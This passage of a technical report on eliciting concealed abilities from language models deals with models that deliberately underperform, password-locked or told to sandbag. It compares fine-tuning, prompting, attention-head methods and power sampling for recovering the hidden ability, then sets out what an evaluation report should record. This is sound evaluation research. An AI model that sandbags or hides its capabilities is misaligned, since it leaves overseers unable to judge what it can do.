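| Password | Mistral base | 57.0% | 57.8% | 39.2% |
| | Mistral instruct | 50.3% | 51.4% | 21.5% |
| Circuit breaking | Mistral base | 60.8% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
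| | Mistral instruct | 25.4% | 28.1% | 34.0% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. It did best on three of the four models told to underperform, but both prompting methods beat it on the password-locked models. The 2024 experiments gave the opposite impression, perhaps partly because the new benchmarks are multiple choice, the format that needed the most demonstrations in 2024. Greenblatt and colleagues also made no special effort to make their models resist prompting, so they didn't claim that prompting would fail.

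Niyigaba and colleagues' own method adjusts a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It picks the heads whose connections to related heads weaken most when the model sandbags. With a trained version of this method, the four models instructed to underperform scored between 63.7% and 76.8% on MMLU, and results varied less between runs than with fine-tuning. The method requires access to the model's internals. No method was best on every model.

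### Would power sampling find a concealed ability?

Neither of these studies tried power sampling. Karan and Du, Ji and colleagues, *Power-SMC*, Guo and colleagues, and *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* did not test it on a model with a deliberately concealed ability. What follows is therefore inferred from how the method works.

A sampler guided only by likelihood should fail where the model gives the correct answer a lower probability than its wrong ones. Password-locking a model deliberately creates this situation by training it to give a weaker model's answers when the password is absent. Sharpening would then make the hidden answers even rarer. Reinforcement learning struggled when correct answers were rare, even with a checker, and power sampling has no checker to favor them.

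Power sampling is even less useful on multiple-choice tests. If the whole answer is one letter, there are almost no later tokens to look ahead to, so power sampling is practically the same as low-temperature sampling. If the model's most likely letter is wrong, power sampling would make that wrong answer more common.

Longer answers could be an exception. Prefill worked well on the password-locked models, which suggests that a different opening can bring out the hidden ability. If the continuation is much more predictable than the weak answers, the power distribution could give the resulting answer more probability than the weak ones. The sampler would still have to propose the opening, which is unlikely at temperature 1/4 if the lock has made it rare.

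A tester could check this without running power sampling. The model writes some answers with the password in the prompt, and a program then computes the log-probabilities of those answers with the password removed. If they are far below those of the answers the locked model normally gives, power sampling has little chance of working. If they are higher, a full test is worth running, with the password score as the ceiling and low-temperature sampling as the baseline.

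Refusals could cause a similar problem in dangerous-capability tests. The power distribution can favour short texts such as refusals, so an accurate power sampler might return one almost every time, even if the model rarely refuses under ordinary sampling. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures that a little fine-tuning can remove, and evaluators should remove them before using power sampling.

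### Practical limits

Power sampling needs token probabilities and a way to continue partial answers, and outside evaluators may not have access to these on a hosted model. If they can see only the output text, they can still try different prompts, sample repeatedly and take a majority vote.

Most published tests use open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although Ji and colleagues included one with 32 billion. *Power-SMC* used MATH500, GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval, in which the model writes one fairly short answer. None of the power-sampling papers named in this section tests a frontier model or a long task in which the model uses tools, so their results are weak evidence about either case.

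Compute alone makes long tasks difficult, because the number of tokens MH generates grows with the square of the length. At the published settings, a 100,000-token run would require generating about 130 million tokens. Dividing the run into 16 blocks would reduce this to about 4.4 million, but each extension would then add 6,250 tokens before MH revised any of them.

Power sampling is also harder to apply when the model uses tools. To regenerate a run from an early point, the program has to restore every file and account to its earlier state, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Tool results can also differ between attempts, so a sampler that keeps the attempts with the most predictable text might select for lucky results and overstate what the model would achieve in one real run. Sharpening each action separately avoids restoring earlier states, but it loses most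 of the lookahead that distinguishes power sampling from low-temperature sampling.

### What to report

Evaluators should settle as many of these choices as they can before seeing the test results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a general protocol for registering an AI evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. A power sampling report needs at least the items in this table. The last column fills them in for one published result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500.

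| Item | What to record | Example from Karan and Du |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, earlier training, prompt and answer parser | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with a plain-text prompt |
| Alpha | The value, and the problems used to choose it | 4, which also did best among the values tried on MATH500 |
| Sampler | Type, proposal temperature, block length, and filters such as top-p | MH, temperature 1/4, blocks of 192 tokens |
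| Steps | Steps per block, or the number of candidates or rollouts | 10 per block |
| Token count | All generated tokens, including rejected ones | 8.84 times ordinary sampling by their formula, about 14.5 times by a fuller count |
| Length limit | The limit, the average length and the share of answers cut off | 3,072 tokens, with an average of 679 |
| Baselines | Scores for cheaper methods and for methods with the same token budget | 49.6% at temperature 1, 69.0% at temperature 1/4 and 78.5% for GRPO; no majority vote or Best-of-N |
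| Seeds | Number of runs, mean and spread | One score, 74.8%; eight later runs by Guo and colleagues averaged 72.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 |
| Diagnostics | Agreement between chains with different starting texts, and the effect of alpha on total log-probability | Likelihood per token, and accuracy by number of steps; no comparison of starting texts |

From this record, an evaluator could fairly write: "With MH power sampling at alpha = 4 and ten steps per block, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers 72% to 75% of MATH500 problems correctly, with one answer per problem and no checker. This is probably 3 to 6 points better than sampling at temperature 1/4, and it uses about 14 times as many tokens."

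Nobody checked whether these chains had converged, so the record doesn't show that a faithful sample from the power distribution would score the same. It also doesn't show that the model solved problems that ordinary sampling would miss, and some of the gain may come from recalling memorised problems.

The power sampling score isn't an upper limit on the model's ability, since a majority vote over ordinary answers from the same model scored higher in Ji and colleagues' tests. If power sampling had added nothing, the evaluator could conclude only that this sampler, at these settings, didn't bring out more ability. Before reporting that a model lacks a dangerous skill, the evaluator would still need to try better prompts, repeated sampling and fine-tuning.
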